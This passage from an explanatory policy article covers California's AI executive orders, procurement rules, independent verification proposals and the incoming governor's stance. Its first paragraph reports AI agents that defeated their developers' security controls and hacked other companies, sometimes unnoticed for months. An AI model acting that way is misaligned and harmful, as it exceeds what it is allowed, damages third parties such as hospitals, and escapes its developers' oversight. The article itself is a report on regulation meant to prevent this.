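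The governor's reasons for issuing N-9-26 show the limits of a purchasing rule. In the order's recitals, published by the California Governor's Office, he described AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. A state contract would have been little help, because the danger arose inside the developers' own operations, and a developer with no government customers could have had the same accident. Canceling the state's chatbot accounts would not stop an agent that was already attacking a hospital's network.

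In recommendations the Governor of California released on November 18, GovOps proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Only legislation could impose these duties on companies that don't want state contracts. Illinois's governor signed a narrower law in July that requires yearly outside audits of major developers, according to StateScoop.

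Purchasing is still useful for setting requirements that are hard to write into general laws. A law can require developers to test whether a model could help build a bioweapon, but it can't easily specify how often a benefits chatbot may give a wrong answer in Vietnamese. The department buying the chatbot can put that limit in the contract and choose who tests the chatbot. By contrast, the November report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers, as Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI observed in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

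The two approaches could also support each other. DGS and CDT could accept a report from a state-approved verifier in place of a company's own account of its safeguards. That would add the kind of outside check that made LEED credible, and small firms would not have to vouch for models they can't inspect. This arrangement will take time, because the criteria for verification organizations are not due until May 2027, and GovOps has until December 2027 to complete the first steps of the auditor law.

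### Can the next governor cancel the order?

Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will be able to rescind or rewrite N-5-26 with an order of his own, because Newsom issued it under the governor's general powers and no statute keeps it in place. If Becerra does nothing, the order's instructions to agencies will remain in effect. But department heads will answer to Becerra, and they tend to treat instructions as less urgent if a new governor never mentions them.

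Casey argued that the order would be "harder to unwind than policy". That would be true of signed contracts, whose terms last until the contracts end or both sides agree to change them. But the agencies may have sent Newsom advice that he has not publicly adopted, and if he takes no action before he leaves, Becerra can ignore it.

Becerra is not known to have said what he will do with N-5-26. His views on AI safety have become firmer since the campaign. CalMatters reported in *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) that in September neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for. In November, as governor-elect, Becerra called the GovOps recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, verification,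 incident reporting and shutdown powers.

He added that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety", and that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". He was talking about the most advanced models, not state contracts, but a certification in which a vendor describes its own safeguards is close to what he was criticizing. If he applies the same standard to purchasing, he may keep the directive but ask DGS and CDT for something stricter than Newsom did.

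Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI safety bills that four legislators have drafted, according to Wolffe (2026) in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. He would like a special session to pass the bills, because they could then take effect immediately. The new Legislature takes office on December 7, which leaves him less than a month to call one, so Becerra will more likely make that decision.
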